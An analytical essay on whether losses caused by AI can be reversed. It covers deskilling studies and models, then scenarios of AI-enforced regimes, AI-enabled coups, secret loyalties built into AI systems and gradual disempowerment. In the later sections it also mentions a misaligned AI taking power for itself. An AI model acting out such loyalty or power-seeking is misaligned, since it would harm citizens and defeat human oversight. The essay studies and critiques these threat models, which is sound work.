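Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, measured how often doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres with and without AI. At three Norwegian clinics, 13 endoscopists did 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again.

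| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Once it was gone, neither group differed significantly from its own starting level. Six of the 13 doctors did worse than at the start, five did better and two stayed about the same.

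Pedersen and colleagues suggest that a loss like the Polish one may disappear after doctors stop using AI. That is possible, but their trial cannot show it. It has no unassisted colonoscopies from the period when the doctors were using AI, so nobody knows whether these doctors got worse in the first place. The experienced group found no more polyps with AI than without it, which may mean that they hardly relied on it. The colonoscopies in the last phase took place, on average, four to six months after those with AI, and the main analysis pooled them. A decline in the first weeks followed by a recovery could therefore look the same as no decline.

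The trial also can't rule out a real loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs from about 23%, which would be a fall, to about 31%, which would be a rise. A fall to 23% would be nearly as bad as the Polish result. Three of the less experienced doctors did only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies in the last phase. Because the trial didn't count polyps under 5 millimetres, it would have missed a loss that affected only small growths.

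Other studies have found no harm, or even a benefit. Okumura and others, whose work Pedersen and colleagues discuss, found that detection without AI did not decline in the three years after AI was introduced, though doctors also gain experience in that time, which could hide a loss of skill. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, studied six endoscopists and found that training with AI improved their later colonoscopies. The review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* calls the evidence on lost skill inconsistent, which seems right.

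### Students with GPT-4

Bastani and others (2025) tested students who had unrestricted access to GPT-4 during four 90-minute sessions. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) reports that these students scored 17% lower than a control group on exams taken without AI. A version called GPT Tutor, which gave hints instead of answers, did not cause this loss.

Students are usually in class to learn something new, so the first group may never have had the missing skill. If so, they have nothing to recover and still need to learn the material. Park and colleagues describe the deficits of students who delegated everything as persistent, and write that those who kept practising "recovered fully". But they report no later test to support either claim, and the GPT Tutor group had no loss to recover from.

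Park and colleagues also cite evidence that 38% of airline pilots failed basic tests of situational awareness after years of flying with autopilots. They treat this failure rate as a 38% loss of skill, but a small decline in every pilot's skill could push many of them below the pass mark. Pilots' manual skills held up better.

None of these studies followed people for long enough after the technology was removed to distinguish slow recovery from a lasting loss of skill. Telling them apart would require repeated unassisted tests over a year or more, with a comparison group that never used AI, to see whether scores kept rising or settled at a lower level.

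### A model in which rebuilding skill takes skill

Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, describes how a trap could arise. The model follows z, the ability of a person or organisation to deal with unfamiliar problems, on a scale from 0 to 1:

dz/dt = ηsz^γ(1 − z) − ρ(1 − s)z

Here s is the amount of practice, also between 0 and 1. The first term is the skill that practice builds, and the second is the skill that decays without it. AI use, a, replaces practice:

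s = 0.85 − 0.6a

Battu's main example sets η = 4, ρ = 1 and γ = 2. These values are illustrations, not estimates from data.

Skill stops changing when the two terms are equal. For any z above zero, that means

z(1 − z) = (1 − s)/(4s)

The left-hand side has a maximum of 1/4, at z = 1/2. The right-hand side is 1/4 when s = 1/2, and larger when there is less practice. A skilled state therefore exists only if s is at least 1/2, which requires AI use to be at most (0.85 − 0.5)/0.6, or 0.583. Above this tipping threshold, everyone's skill declines towards zero.

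Below the threshold, the equation has two solutions. The higher one is the stable skilled state, and the lower one is a point of no return, below which skill declines even though the skilled state still exists.

| AI use | Practice | Skilled state | Point of no return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 0.583 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
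| above 0.583 | below 0.50 | none | none |

The first row matters most for people who want to take their work back. If they stop using AI altogether, the point of no return is a skill level of only 0.046, so someone whose skill has dropped from 0.95 to 0.10 will recover through ordinary practice. If they only reduce their AI use to 0.5, they need a remaining skill level of about 0.29 to recover.

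Getting below 0.046 also takes a long time. If skill halves every year without practice, then according to the equation, a skilled person who raised AI use to its maximum of 1 would fall below 0.046 after about seven years. With AI use at 0.6, just past the tipping threshold, it would take about 46 years. As with the ice sheet, people can cross the threshold and still have time to turn back.

Recovery slows near the point of no return. Under the same assumption about decay, someone who gives up AI with a skill of 0.10 needs a little over six years to get back to 0.5, while someone who gives it up at 0.05 needs about 27 years. Researchers who followed the second person for five years might conclude that the skill was gone for good, when it was recovering very slowly.

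Below 0.046, reducing AI use cannot help because it is already zero. Reviving a skill that has almost vanished would require practice to rise close to 1, which in the formula corresponds to AI use of −0.25. AI use cannot be negative, so the return threshold is out of reach, as it is for lakes that stay murky even when no phosphorus flows in.

However, people can still raise practice directly. With full practice (s = 1), the decay term disappears and any skill above zero grows. Someone at 0.04 would need about 15 months of full practice to get back above 0.046, after which normal practice would be enough to complete the recovery. As with removing fish from a lake for a few years, the temporary treatment has a permanent effect. Skill in this model also approaches zero without reaching it, so the loss is at most irreversible in practice.

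### The assumption that creates the trap

The trap exists only because Battu assumes that γ is greater than 1. At γ = 2 and low skill, halving skill cuts the gain from practice to about a quarter but cuts decay only to half. At a low enough skill level, decay therefore always exceeds the gain from practice unless practice is complete.

At γ = 1, gain and decay shrink together as skill falls, so the amount of practice alone determines which is larger. With Battu's other values unchanged, maximum AI use would reduce skill to 0.25, and giving up AI would bring it back to 0.96 from any starting point above zero.

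Battu argues that γ > 1 because rebuilding a weak skill often requires mentors, established routines and some existing competence. This is a reason to expect the effect, but no one has measured γ for any real skill. The assumption also fits individuals poorly. In this model, a beginner with a skill of 0.02 would never learn anything from ordinary practice, but real beginners can become experts because other people teach them. The assumption is more plausible for a whole profession, because a profession that loses its skill also loses its teachers. If the profession also left no usable records, reviving it would pose the same problem as reviving a language that died without texts.

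The model also suggests why a loss might go unnoticed. Familiar work can continue as before, so an organisation that tracks only its daily output would not see the loss. The missing skill matters only when conditions change and people have to find a new way of working. In Battu's model, the rate at which they switch is roughly proportional to e^(−B/z), where z is skill and B is larger when the new way is harder to reach. If B is 1, a fall in skill from 0.8 to 0.4 makes the switch about 3.5 times slower, and a further fall to 0.2 makes it another 12 times slower.

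To test for a trap, Battu proposes bringing groups to the same level of AI use by different routes and then giving them unfamiliar problems. If the groups do equally well, their history does not matter. If they differ, giving extra training to a randomly chosen part of each group would show whether the gap can be closed.

### Does a nearly absorbing state hold people?

Park and colleagues also start from practice and decay, but let people choose how much work to hand over. H is human skill and D is the share of work that people delegate to AI:

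dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The constants α and β set the speed of learning and forgetting. A small constant ε, set at 0.01, allows people with no skill to start regaining it as soon as they do some of the work themselves, so H = 0 is only nearly absorbing. If ε were zero, they would learn nothing however much they practised, and H = 0 would be an absorbing state.

Park and colleagues still consider recovery practically infeasible. With α = 0.05 and no delegation, they calculate that people starting from zero need about 2,000 time units to regain half of their skill. That number is 1/(αε), the time it would take to regain all of it if learning stayed as slow as at the very start. But in their equation, learning speeds up as skill returns. With D = 0, the exact time to reach H = 1/2 is

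T = ln[(0.5 + ε)/(0.5ε)] / [α(1 + ε)]

For ε = 0.01, this is about 4.6/α, or 92 time units instead of 2,000. A sensitivity analysis in the same paper gives a recovery time of 77.8 for the same ε, which is also inconsistent with 2,000.

With β = 0.03, the paper's standard value, skill recovers faster than it is lost. It takes 77 time units to fall from 0.5 to 0.05 under full delegation, and 55 to return to 0.5 once people stop delegating.

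For any fixed amount of delegation, this equation has only one stable level of skill, so skill alone cannot produce a trap. The trap comes from a second equation, which describes how delegation changes:

dD/dt = D(1 − D)[g(K − H) + pD]

K is the AI's capability, g is how strongly people respond to the difference between that and their own skill, and p is the pressure to do what others do. People with little skill see that the AI does better work, so they delegate more and get less practice. This keeps them stuck at low skill, although their skill would return if they stopped delegating.

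The same equation shows how long a withdrawal of AI has to last. When few people use AI, its use spreads if H is below K and dies out if H is above K. If K is 0.9 and skill has fallen to 0.05, people need about 98 time units without AI, or they will start delegating again when it returns. If K is 1 or more, delegation spreads however skilled people are, and only a lasting limit on it preserves their skill. Park and colleagues put GPT-4.1, from April 2025, at 0.96 on their average of four benchmarks, but a benchmark score is an uncertain guide to how well a system does a whole job.

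They also report that skill collapses abruptly when K passes about 0.85. This threshold comes from simulations with random variation, but in the equations the skilled state stays stable up to K = 1. The simulated people start with a skill of about 0.8 and delegate more when the AI is better than they are, so the threshold may partly depend on that starting value.

### The fit to school test scores

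The main empirical test in *The enrichment paradox* uses mathematics scores from PISA, the international school tests run by the OECD. The average score fell from 500 in 2003 to 472 in 2022. Park and colleagues fitted their skill equation to 102 scores from 15 countries and explained 94.6% of the variation with three parameters.

The fit is weak evidence for the model. It uses the share of each country's population on the internet as the measure of delegation. That share reached 97% in Sweden in 2022, but Swedish pupils were not delegating 97% of their mathematics to machines. ChatGPT was released only in November 2022, so the scores contain almost no information about chatbots.

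The count of three parameters is also misleading. Park and colleagues leave out the starting level that the equation needs for each country, but they count the 15 country-specific values in a rival model of simple exponential decline. The rival model explained slightly more of the variation, 96.1%, and separate straight lines for each country explained 98.1%.

The fitted learning rate is α = 0.013. If the time unit is a year, people starting from zero would need about 350 years of practice, without delegating any work to AI, to reach half of full skill. Children go from almost no mathematics to reasonable competence in about ten years of school, so the fitted α does not measure how fast people learn.

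Park and colleagues acknowledge that the test scores do not establish cause and effect. They also accept that the evidence supports their rates of decay but not their threshold or the trap, which remain predictions of the equations.

### Investment firms and the two thresholds

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, model when lost skill creates hysteresis in investment firms that choose between AI and human judgment. A fund manager who departs from what most others do and then performs badly may be dismissed. When this career pressure passes a tipping threshold, most firms switch to AI, and human judgment gets worse through disuse. Firms then switch back only if the pressure falls below the threshold at which they adopted AI.

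If skills did not decay, according to Meng and Chen's theorem, the two thresholds would coincide. The theorem applies to markets that meet four conditions:

- AI systems tend to make the same errors.
- Trades move prices, and prices can in turn affect the value of the assets.
- AI becomes more attractive to each firm as more firms use it.
- No characteristic of the firms, such as skill, changes over time.

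The theorem is hard to reconcile with another of their results, which allows two stable outcomes at the same career pressure. The ball in two valleys also has two stable states, and its thresholds differ even though its equation includes no decaying skill. The thresholds would coincide only if firms could abandon AI together as soon as the pressure dropped, and none of the four conditions makes that possible. The safer conclusion is that decaying skill can widen the gap between the thresholds.

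Whether the decay is permanent depends on which of their formulas one uses. The simpler one has no term for relearning, so human judgment never improves again, however long a firm goes without AI. With the more detailed one, it can improve. At their decay rate of 0.02 per period, managers who stop relying on AI regain half of their lost precision in about 35 of the roughly 250 periods in a simulated year.

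In one simulation, the move to AI took about eight years and the return took more than 15. The difference is evidence of slow recovery, but not of a second threshold.

### Protected practice

If people lose skill because they stop practising, the obvious remedy is to reserve some work for them. The models differ on how much work this requires. In Battu's example, a skilled state persists as long as practice stays above 0.5. Park and colleagues simulated rules that made people do a fixed share of tasks without AI, with K at 0.9. Skill ended at 0.16 without a rule, 0.31 when the required share was 20% and 0.53 when it was 40%.

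The paper emphasises that the 20% rule preserves 92% more skill than no rule, but the rule still leaves people with less than a third of full skill. Under the paper's skill equation and standard values, people who did exactly 20% of the work and delegated the rest would eventually have under 1% of full skill. To keep a substantial amount, they would have to do more than β/(α + β) of the work, or 37.5%. The simulation probably gives a better result because its AI can do only 70% of tasks, so people also practise on the other 30%. An employer should not take 20% as a safe minimum.

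Some institutions already encourage people to practice without automation. The US Federal Aviation Administration recommends that pilots fly manually more often when their workload is low. Meng and Chen propose regular drills in which investment firms work without AI. Battu suggests that people make their own diagnosis before they see the AI's answer, so that they keep the tool but still do the part of the work that builds skill. The best evidence for this approach comes from GPT Tutor, but it covers only a few sessions.

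Practising a skill without AI can sometimes harm other people. The less experienced Norwegian doctors found polyps in 39.5% of colonoscopies with AI and 31.9% before they had it. If AI caused the whole difference, practising without it would mean a missed finding in roughly eight of every 100 patients. The experienced doctors found no more with AI, so they could practise without it at little risk to patients. Doctors could also practise on recorded colonoscopies, where missing a polyp harms nobody.

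Employers have their own reason to allow too little practice. Battu points out that they benefit immediately from faster work, while others bear part of the later harm from lost skill. For example, doctors trained with AI at one hospital may move to another that doesn't have it.

Practice also requires staff. An employer that has kept its staff can give them back some of their old tasks within a week, but one that has dismissed them must first find and train new people. A government that has replaced its officials with AI systems would have to do the same.

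## A government whose rules are enforced by AI systems

No government has handed the enforcement of its rules to AI systems. Some researchers think that one could, and that it might then be impossible to remove that government from power. This scenario depends on technology that does not yet exist.

Enforcement by AI systems would remove a weakness that all governments have shared, which is that they depend on people to carry out their laws, and those people can refuse. If enough police officers, soldiers, tax inspectors and clerks refuse, the government falls, however many votes its constitution requires for an amendment.

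### Hidden opposition in 1989

The communist governments of Eastern Europe looked secure at the beginning of 1989, and most had fallen by the end of the year. In *Now Out of Never* (1991), the economist Timur Kuran explained why almost nobody predicted this. People who opposed the government kept quiet because speaking out could cost them a job or their freedom. Each had a threshold, the number of others who would have to protest before they joined. As a protest grew, joining it became safer, which drew in people with higher thresholds. Since people hid their real opinions, a country could be one small event away from revolution and still look calm, even to those who would soon take part.

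About 70,000 people marched in Leipzig on 9 October 1989, and the security forces let them pass. In a poll a few months later, 76% of East Germans said the revolution had taken them completely by surprise.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) that one person can determine whether a protest grows. Suppose that each of 100 people will join a protest once a certain number of others have joined, and that these thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 protests alone, which brings out the person with threshold 1. Those two bring out the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are protesting. If the second person's threshold is 2 instead of 1, the first person still protests but nobody joins, because everyone else is waiting for at least two others. An opinion poll could hardly tell the two groups apart,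 since they differ only slightly in one person's threshold.

A government can therefore last for decades if it keeps the first few would-be protesters at home. AI could help it do this long before machines replace any soldiers, because a system that finds every lone protester within minutes stops them before others join. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) contains a related warning that perfect enforcement by AI agents could obstruct legal reform.

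### An illustration with police officers and machines

Even a large crowd has to get past the people who enforce the rules. Some invented numbers illustrate what happens to the return threshold when AI systems take over enforcement.

Suppose a town has 100 residents and 10 police officers, and each officer who obeys orders can hold back five protesters. If all 10 obeyed, it would take 51 protesters to overwhelm them. But the officers have friends in the crowd, and one officer stops obeying for every 10 protesters. At 36 protesters, three officers have stopped obeying and the other seven can hold back only 35, so the government falls. The machines in this example are as strong as the officers but always obey.

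| Who enforces the rules | Protesters needed to bring the government down |
|---|---|
| 10 officers, some of whom stop obeying | 36 |
| 10 machines | 51 |
| 15 machines | 76 |
| 20 machines | 101 |

The rise from 36 to 51 comes from loyalty alone. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) makes the same point about real regimes, which can never be sure of their human supporters but could more easily secure permanent loyalty from AI. The further rise comes from the number of machines. With 20 machines, even Granovetter's first group, in which all 100 people join, is one person short. The return threshold is then outside the feasible range, as it is in a lake that stays murky even when no phosphorus flows in.

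The control parameter here is the number of residents who resist. While people enforce the rules, 36 residents can bring down a government that plans to buy enforcement machines. Once 20 machines are at work, it would take 101 residents, more than the town has.

This result requires the machines to run without human labor. If eight technicians must service them every week to keep them working, those eight can end the regime by staying at home. The return threshold would then be 8, lower than it was under human police. The scenario is therefore much harder to achieve than a police force that includes robots, because the government must also replace the people who supply its electricity and repair its equipment.

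### Could a state do without human cooperation?

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that a government whose rules are enforced by AI could last for a very long time. It assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Holden Karnofsky, who had argued that AI might make societies stable for billions of years, admitted in *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021) that his case was "pretty hand-wavy" and had no detailed technical report behind it. *AGI and Lock-in* supplies much of the missing detail.

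The argument begins with how a state could preserve its goals. A written constitution leaves questions open, and once its authors die, nobody can ask them what they would think of a new technology. A state could instead store an AI system that had discussed many difficult cases with the founders, and start a fresh copy whenever a dispute arose.

Comparing copies kept in different places could also correct errors. Suppose each copy of a digit has a 1% chance of going wrong before the next check, independently of the others. With three copies, the majority is wrong about once in 3,400 checks. With five it is wrong once in 100,000, and with seven about once in 3 million. The copies have to be far apart so that one fire can't destroy them all.

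Preserving a goal is easier than making sure officials keep pursuing it. AI officials would have to keep learning, and what they learned might change their goals. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the state could frequently reset them to a tested version and have less experienced copies supervise the more experienced ones. It could put important decisions to a vote among many copies. If an idea kept making its systems disagree, it could forbid anyone to study that idea, even if this ended progress in philosophy.

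Voting among the copies removes random errors, as it does with the stored digits, but not errors that all the copies share, and copies of one system are likely to share many. Giving the copies different experiences, as the proposal does, would help only with errors that come from experience.

The state would also have to defend itself. Finnveden and colleagues consider a state that already has unchallenged military and economic dominance and can produce as many loyal AI systems as it needs. At the extreme, it could assign one AI to watch each person. They estimate that renting enough computing power to match a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022. For 8 billion people, that is about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times what the world economy produced at the time. If the price fell a hundredfold, the annual cost would be $7 trillion. Past prices fell 6- to 300-fold per decade, and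 at those rates a hundredfold drop would take 8 to 26 years. They think that much less surveillance would probably be enough.

Finnveden and colleagues claim only that such a state is feasible, not that anyone is likely to build it. A large majority of the world's economic and military powers would have to agree to it, and developers would first have to learn how to give an AI system the goals they intend, which they cannot yet do reliably. If both conditions were met, they think the state could last for millions of years and perhaps trillions. They consider their arguments about storage and defence solid but are less sure about keeping the goals of AI systems stable.

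To have an even chance of lasting a million years, a state would need to keep its yearly risk of collapse from all causes to about 1 in 1.4 million. At a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000, it would have an even chance of lasting about 700 years, which is still longer than most states have lasted.

### Rulers who entrench themselves in stages

A state would not need that level of safety at the start. The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), describes leaders who can expect to hold power for 10 years and use that time to make another 20 very likely, then use those 20 to make another 40 very likely. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

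Whether the leaders can keep power forever depends on how fast their risk of losing it falls. Suppose that each stage lasts twice as long as the one before and that the leaders have a 10% chance of losing power in each. After ten stages, or about 10,000 years, they have a 35% chance of still being in power, and that chance keeps falling towards zero. If the risk instead halves with each stage, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, they have an 81% chance of never losing power. In the terms used for groups of AI agents, the first regime is metastable and the second might become absorbing. Even if the leaders are very likely to keep power through each stage, they are likely to keep it forever only if the risks shrink so quickly that their sum stays small however many stages there are.

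MacAskill gives reasons to expect the risks to such a regime to fall over time. Rulers might live indefinitely or leave exact digital copies of themselves in office. Once inventors had discovered everything, no new weapon or medium of communication could upset the existing order. He also expects rulers to be able to choose the preferences of the beings they create, most of which would probably be AI systems, so citizens would sincerely support the dictatorship. In Kuran's terms, there would be no hidden opposition for a protest to bring out.

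MacAskill also requires that outsiders be unable to interfere, either because one power dominates the world or because defence is so much easier than attack that no state can conquer another. Castles and trenches each gave defenders the advantage until new weapons ended it. He thinks that settling distant star systems could make the defenders' advantage last.

Ageing may limit dictators' rule less than one might expect. Finnveden and colleagues mention an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would have stayed in power only four years longer without ageing. If that is right, most dictators lose power for other reasons, and living longer would do little to keep them in power unless AI also addressed those reasons.

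### With a coup and without one

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group could get into such a position. People who want to seize a state have always needed the help of soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse. The paper describes three conditions under which AI could remove this check. The AI systems that do the state's work might obey only its leader, someone might build a secret loyalty into systems that everyone else trusts, or a few people might keep the most capable AI to themselves. Any of these might be enough for a coup, but holding power afterwards would take the kind of enforcement described above.

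In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe a similar loss of control in which no one seizes power. They argue that economies and states serve people fairly well partly because they need people. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a reason to keep those citizens healthy, educated and reasonably content. That reason weakens if the taxes come from AI companies instead, and citizens who vote or strike have less leverage.

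Wages have made up around 60% of American economic output for over a century, according to Kulveit and colleagues, so a general strike would stop most of the country's business. If AI did nearly all the work, few people would notice a strike. As AI took over more jobs, each striker would matter less and it would take more of them to force a concession, until even a strike by everyone would not be enough. Workers would then be in the same position as the town with 20 machines, although here nobody would have intended it.

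Their scenario has conditions too. AI has to become better or cheaper than people at almost everything, firms and states that keep people in charge have to lose out to competitors, and governments have to fail to agree on limits. They expect this failure because the companies that profit from AI would use their money to influence politics and public opinion. They call the result "effectively irreversible" in one place and permanent in another, but these are different claims.

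In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that scenarios of this kind contain only feedback that makes matters worse. People would see what was happening, organise against it and sometimes win, so the path could branch or reverse. He notes that their beliefs about AI, accurate or not, would affect what they did, just as customers can ruin a sound bank by believing it is about to fail.

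The objection is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth, and history supports it. It is less convincing about the late stages, because earlier protest movements could strike, refuse to serve in the army or withhold taxes, and in this scenario people lose those means. Both sides may be right about different periods, with resistance likely to succeed while people still do most of the work and much less likely to succeed afterwards. In that case the important unknown is how long the first period lasts, and Jedlička's argument gives some reason to think that people would use that time to resist.

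### Ways back

Turning back is easiest before a state depends on AI systems to enforce its rules, and developers can still stop. In 2026 developers paused some training and later resumed it, so some of these decisions can still be reversed.

If a state installed AI enforcement, another state might remove it. Foreign armies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years. An outside power doesn't need the cooperation of the people inside, so it can succeed even when no uprising could be large enough. The usual reply is that one country or alliance could extend its lead in AI until it dominated the world, leaving no outside power to intervene. MacAskill adds that rival states could sign treaties and have AI systems enforce them, which would remove war as a source of change. Both replies depend on further events that may not happen. A single country with AI police and strong neighbours is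 much less secure than the world state that *AGI and Lock-in* describes.

Rulers may also fall out with one another. If the machines obey a council of five, three members may be able to change the whole system, and some regimes have ended this way without a mass uprising. The founders could prevent this by having the machines obey a fixed constitution instead of any person, but then the founders couldn't change the rules either. Finnveden and colleagues concede that almost nobody may want to build a state whose goal they could never change. If a ruler keeps the power to override the machines, the regime can still be changed, at least by the ruler and by anyone who can persuade or replace them. A strictly permanent regime therefore requires founders who want power badly enough to seize it but are willing to give it up to a machine.

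Faults in the AI might end the regime too. The systems might drift from their original goals despite the resets, or a hacker might take control of them. Finnveden and colleagues list cybersecurity among their main uncertainties, since an attack could spread through a centralised system in a way that it couldn't through many separate ones. But a fault that ends the regime does not necessarily bring back the previous government. If the systems are loyal to nobody and more capable than people, they may stay in charge. In a comment on *AI-enabled coups*, one reader argues that a person who uses AI to seize power would make it very easy for a misaligned AI to take that power for itself, because the person has to trust the AI and has few humans left to help control it. In the ball-and-valley picture, a fault may push the ball out of its valley, but the ball could then roll further from where it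 started.

Finally, the founders might build in rules for amendment. An AI system could enforce a constitution that voters can change, and it could refuse orders from a government that had lost an election. Finnveden and colleagues think it may be good for a state to resist all change except from a few approved sources, such as voting and moral reflection. The return threshold would then be a number of votes, which is again within the feasible range. AI enforcement could even make change easier, because a defeated president could not use soldiers to stay in office.

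How well an amendment rule works depends on its terms. Poland and Hungary had amendment rules and still ended up with laws that took more votes to repeal than to pass. Politicians there could at least argue over a way around the rules. Perfect enforcement would leave no way around them, so a badly drafted amendment clause might trap people even if they all agreed it was a mistake. A founder who expects to make mistakes therefore has good reason to require only a modest majority for amendments and to let voters change the amendment clause itself.

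### Which losses would be permanent

Most of these regimes would be irreversible only in practice. No law of physics prevents someone from switching off a computer, and even the most durable state in *AGI and Lock-in* could meet a stronger alien civilisation or run out of usable energy. The people living under such a regime may be unable to end it, but a ruler or an outsider might be able to. Pols and Romijn's question of who would have to reverse the change therefore matters more here than in most cases.

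A change can also last because the people who could reverse it don't want to. MacAskill points out that defining lock-in as a state no one can leave misses cases where rulers could change society at any time but never choose to. The distinction hardly matters to their subjects, but it matters for predictions, because a ruler's mind may change more easily than a law of nature.

Some losses would be impossible to undo. If a regime destroyed the only records of a language or of its own crimes, no later government could restore them. People who spent their whole lives under the regime would not get those lives back, even if it ended after 80 years and the country recovered completely.

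Human extinction is strictly irreversible for everyone who died. Whether the species could be brought back depends on what survived, as it does for the bucardo, and someone other than humans would need a reason to try. MacAskill distinguishes the loss of humans from the loss of civilisation. He thinks another species would more likely than not develop advanced intelligence if most other mammals survived, and he gives a roughly 50% chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe if no other species did. Together, these guesses imply about a 75% chance of some civilisation here in the very long run. They are personal estimates about events nobody has observed, and a new civilisation would not replace this one for anyone who cared about it.

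The gradual version is also irreversible in practice. People who still controlled some resources and had records of how they used to govern themselves could in principle take the work back. But they would first have to relearn it, which may be very slow if nobody has practised it for a generation, and they would be competing with AI systems that did it better. If people had lost even the means to feed themselves, which Kulveit and colleagues consider possible, the loss of self-government could become strictly irreversible.

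### Tipping points in recent work on AI and society

Several publications from 2026 apply thresholds and hysteresis to how societies use AI. The thresholds come from equations or argument, because there is no society to observe that gave AI this much power and then tried to take it back.

Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, offers the most complete model, on a narrow subject. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to override a high-risk AI system, but a client cannot see whether a provider's staff still have the skill to do it. A provider can vouch for them by promising a large payment if the work fails. Under English law, courts may refuse to enforce such a promise if the sum is out of all proportion to the interest it protects. Let m be the multiple of the actual loss that the market expects courts to enforce. In Bauer's model, each round of court decisions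 produces a new target for m:

D(m) = 1 + λF(m)

F(m) is the share of cases in which m is high enough for skilled providers to set themselves apart from unskilled ones. The number λ is the most that courts would add to plain compensation if they saw that such promises worked. At m = 1 the promises never work, so F is zero and courts go on enforcing plain compensation. A second, more generous outcome needs some m above 1 at which D(m) = m, and therefore

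λ = (m − 1)/F(m)

If λ is below the smallest value that the right-hand side can take, the generous outcome does not exist. Bauer's figures for England imply a λ of 3, which puts the generous outcome near m = 4. The dividing line between the two outcomes is at m = 1.77. A market that starts above it rises towards 4, and one that starts below it falls to 1.

Insurers can push the market across that line. If they stop covering AI work, providers may be unable to promise more than, say, 1.5 times the loss, and m starts to fall. If the insurers return after one period, there is no lasting effect. If they stay away until m is below 1.77, m keeps falling to 1 and stays there even after they return. Bauer derives this hysteresis step by step and has checked the core of the proof by computer.

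The inputs are much less certain than the proof. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm and discloses this, calibrated λ and F from legal sources and an earlier model, not from data. No court that Bauer knows of has yet recognised the interest the model depends on. The trap is also metastable, meaning that random variation in what the market expects eventually restores the generous outcome. This takes about 10³⁵ periods at one level of variation and about 10,000 at three times that level, and nobody has measured the real level. Lawyers may not have to wait, because they can write the payment into the contract in a form the penalty rule does not cover. The harm from the trap is then at most the cost of redrafting.

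Bellanca (2026), in *When Frontiers Do Not Convert*, asks when a society can adapt and correct the technology it uses. He measures the openness of the channels through which people use AI, such as cloud services and models, by

D = 1 − Σ πκ

where π is the share of use that passes through a channel and κ runs from 0 for an open channel to 1 for a closed one. One consequence is that a country may be unable to reach the openness it needs. Suppose that 70% of its AI use runs through foreign companies, and that nothing it does can bring their κ below 0.8. Even if it opened every domestic channel completely, D could not exceed 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.44. If it needed 0.5 to keep control of its own systems, no domestic law would be enough, though an agreement with the other country might be.

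In Bellanca's model, when some channels are easier to reopen than others, leaving a closed system is also delayed and depends on the system's past. He lists ways researchers could observe each quantity "in principle", including procurement contracts and records of use. The 70% and 0.8 above are invented, and real values would have to come from such records. Until someone collects them, a government can use the framework to decide what to measure, but not to estimate how close it is to a threshold.

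*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) makes a much larger claim with less support. It argues that governments guided by AI would chase visible crises and neglect slow problems until too few people could still question the AI's decisions. Recovery would be infeasible once human capacity fell below a critical level. In the paper's simulations, governments reach that level in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 if they adopt common safeguards, such as a register through which people can contest decisions.

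Sahoo's case for the critical level rests on budgets. Institutions could rebuild the lost expertise, but rational ones would not pay for it. The loss is therefore irreversible only in practice, and only if no government ever chooses to spend the money. The simulated dates are only as reliable as their assumptions, and nobody has measured the critical level in a real ministry. Sahoo's remedies include budgets for prevention that only a supermajority could change. Such a rule would be harder to repeal than to pass, so it would itself be a form of entrenchment, adopted to prevent another kind.

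*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) models a loop in which institutions influence users, users influence AI systems, and AI systems influence institutions. Each step slows change a little more, so the loop "may be harder to escape" than one person's fixed habits. The model shows how values could become stuck, and how the effect could spread faster from people with many connections. The claim that a real society would find the loop hard to escape is a conjecture.

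The broadest claim comes from a 2026 press release by the Oxford Sustainable Finance Group, *AI could push society past points of no return, new research warns*. The group and the research firm Theia Finance Labs propose "Silicon Boundaries" in nine areas, from mental health to financial markets. Each boundary is the point at which AI's harms begin to outweigh its benefits, and crossing it could trigger tipping points from which society cannot recover.

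The threshold where disadvantages outweigh benefits is different from a tipping point, because it can be crossed without any feedback that keeps things that way, as when a town builds one road too many and later closes it. To show that a boundary is also a tipping point, the researchers would have to find a feedback strong enough to carry the change further by itself. To show that society cannot recover, they would also have to find out what happens when people use less AI again.

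Jakob Thomä, who runs Theia Finance Labs, says that better institutions can move the boundaries outwards. That is reasonable, since thresholds in lakes and forests also depend on other conditions. But it makes the boundaries harder to test, because when a society passes a supposed boundary unharmed, either the boundary was wrong or the society may have moved it. The group plans to develop indicators and have experts score them as part of a three-year programme. If it publishes each boundary and the conditions assumed before anyone knows the outcome, later data could show that a boundary was wrong.
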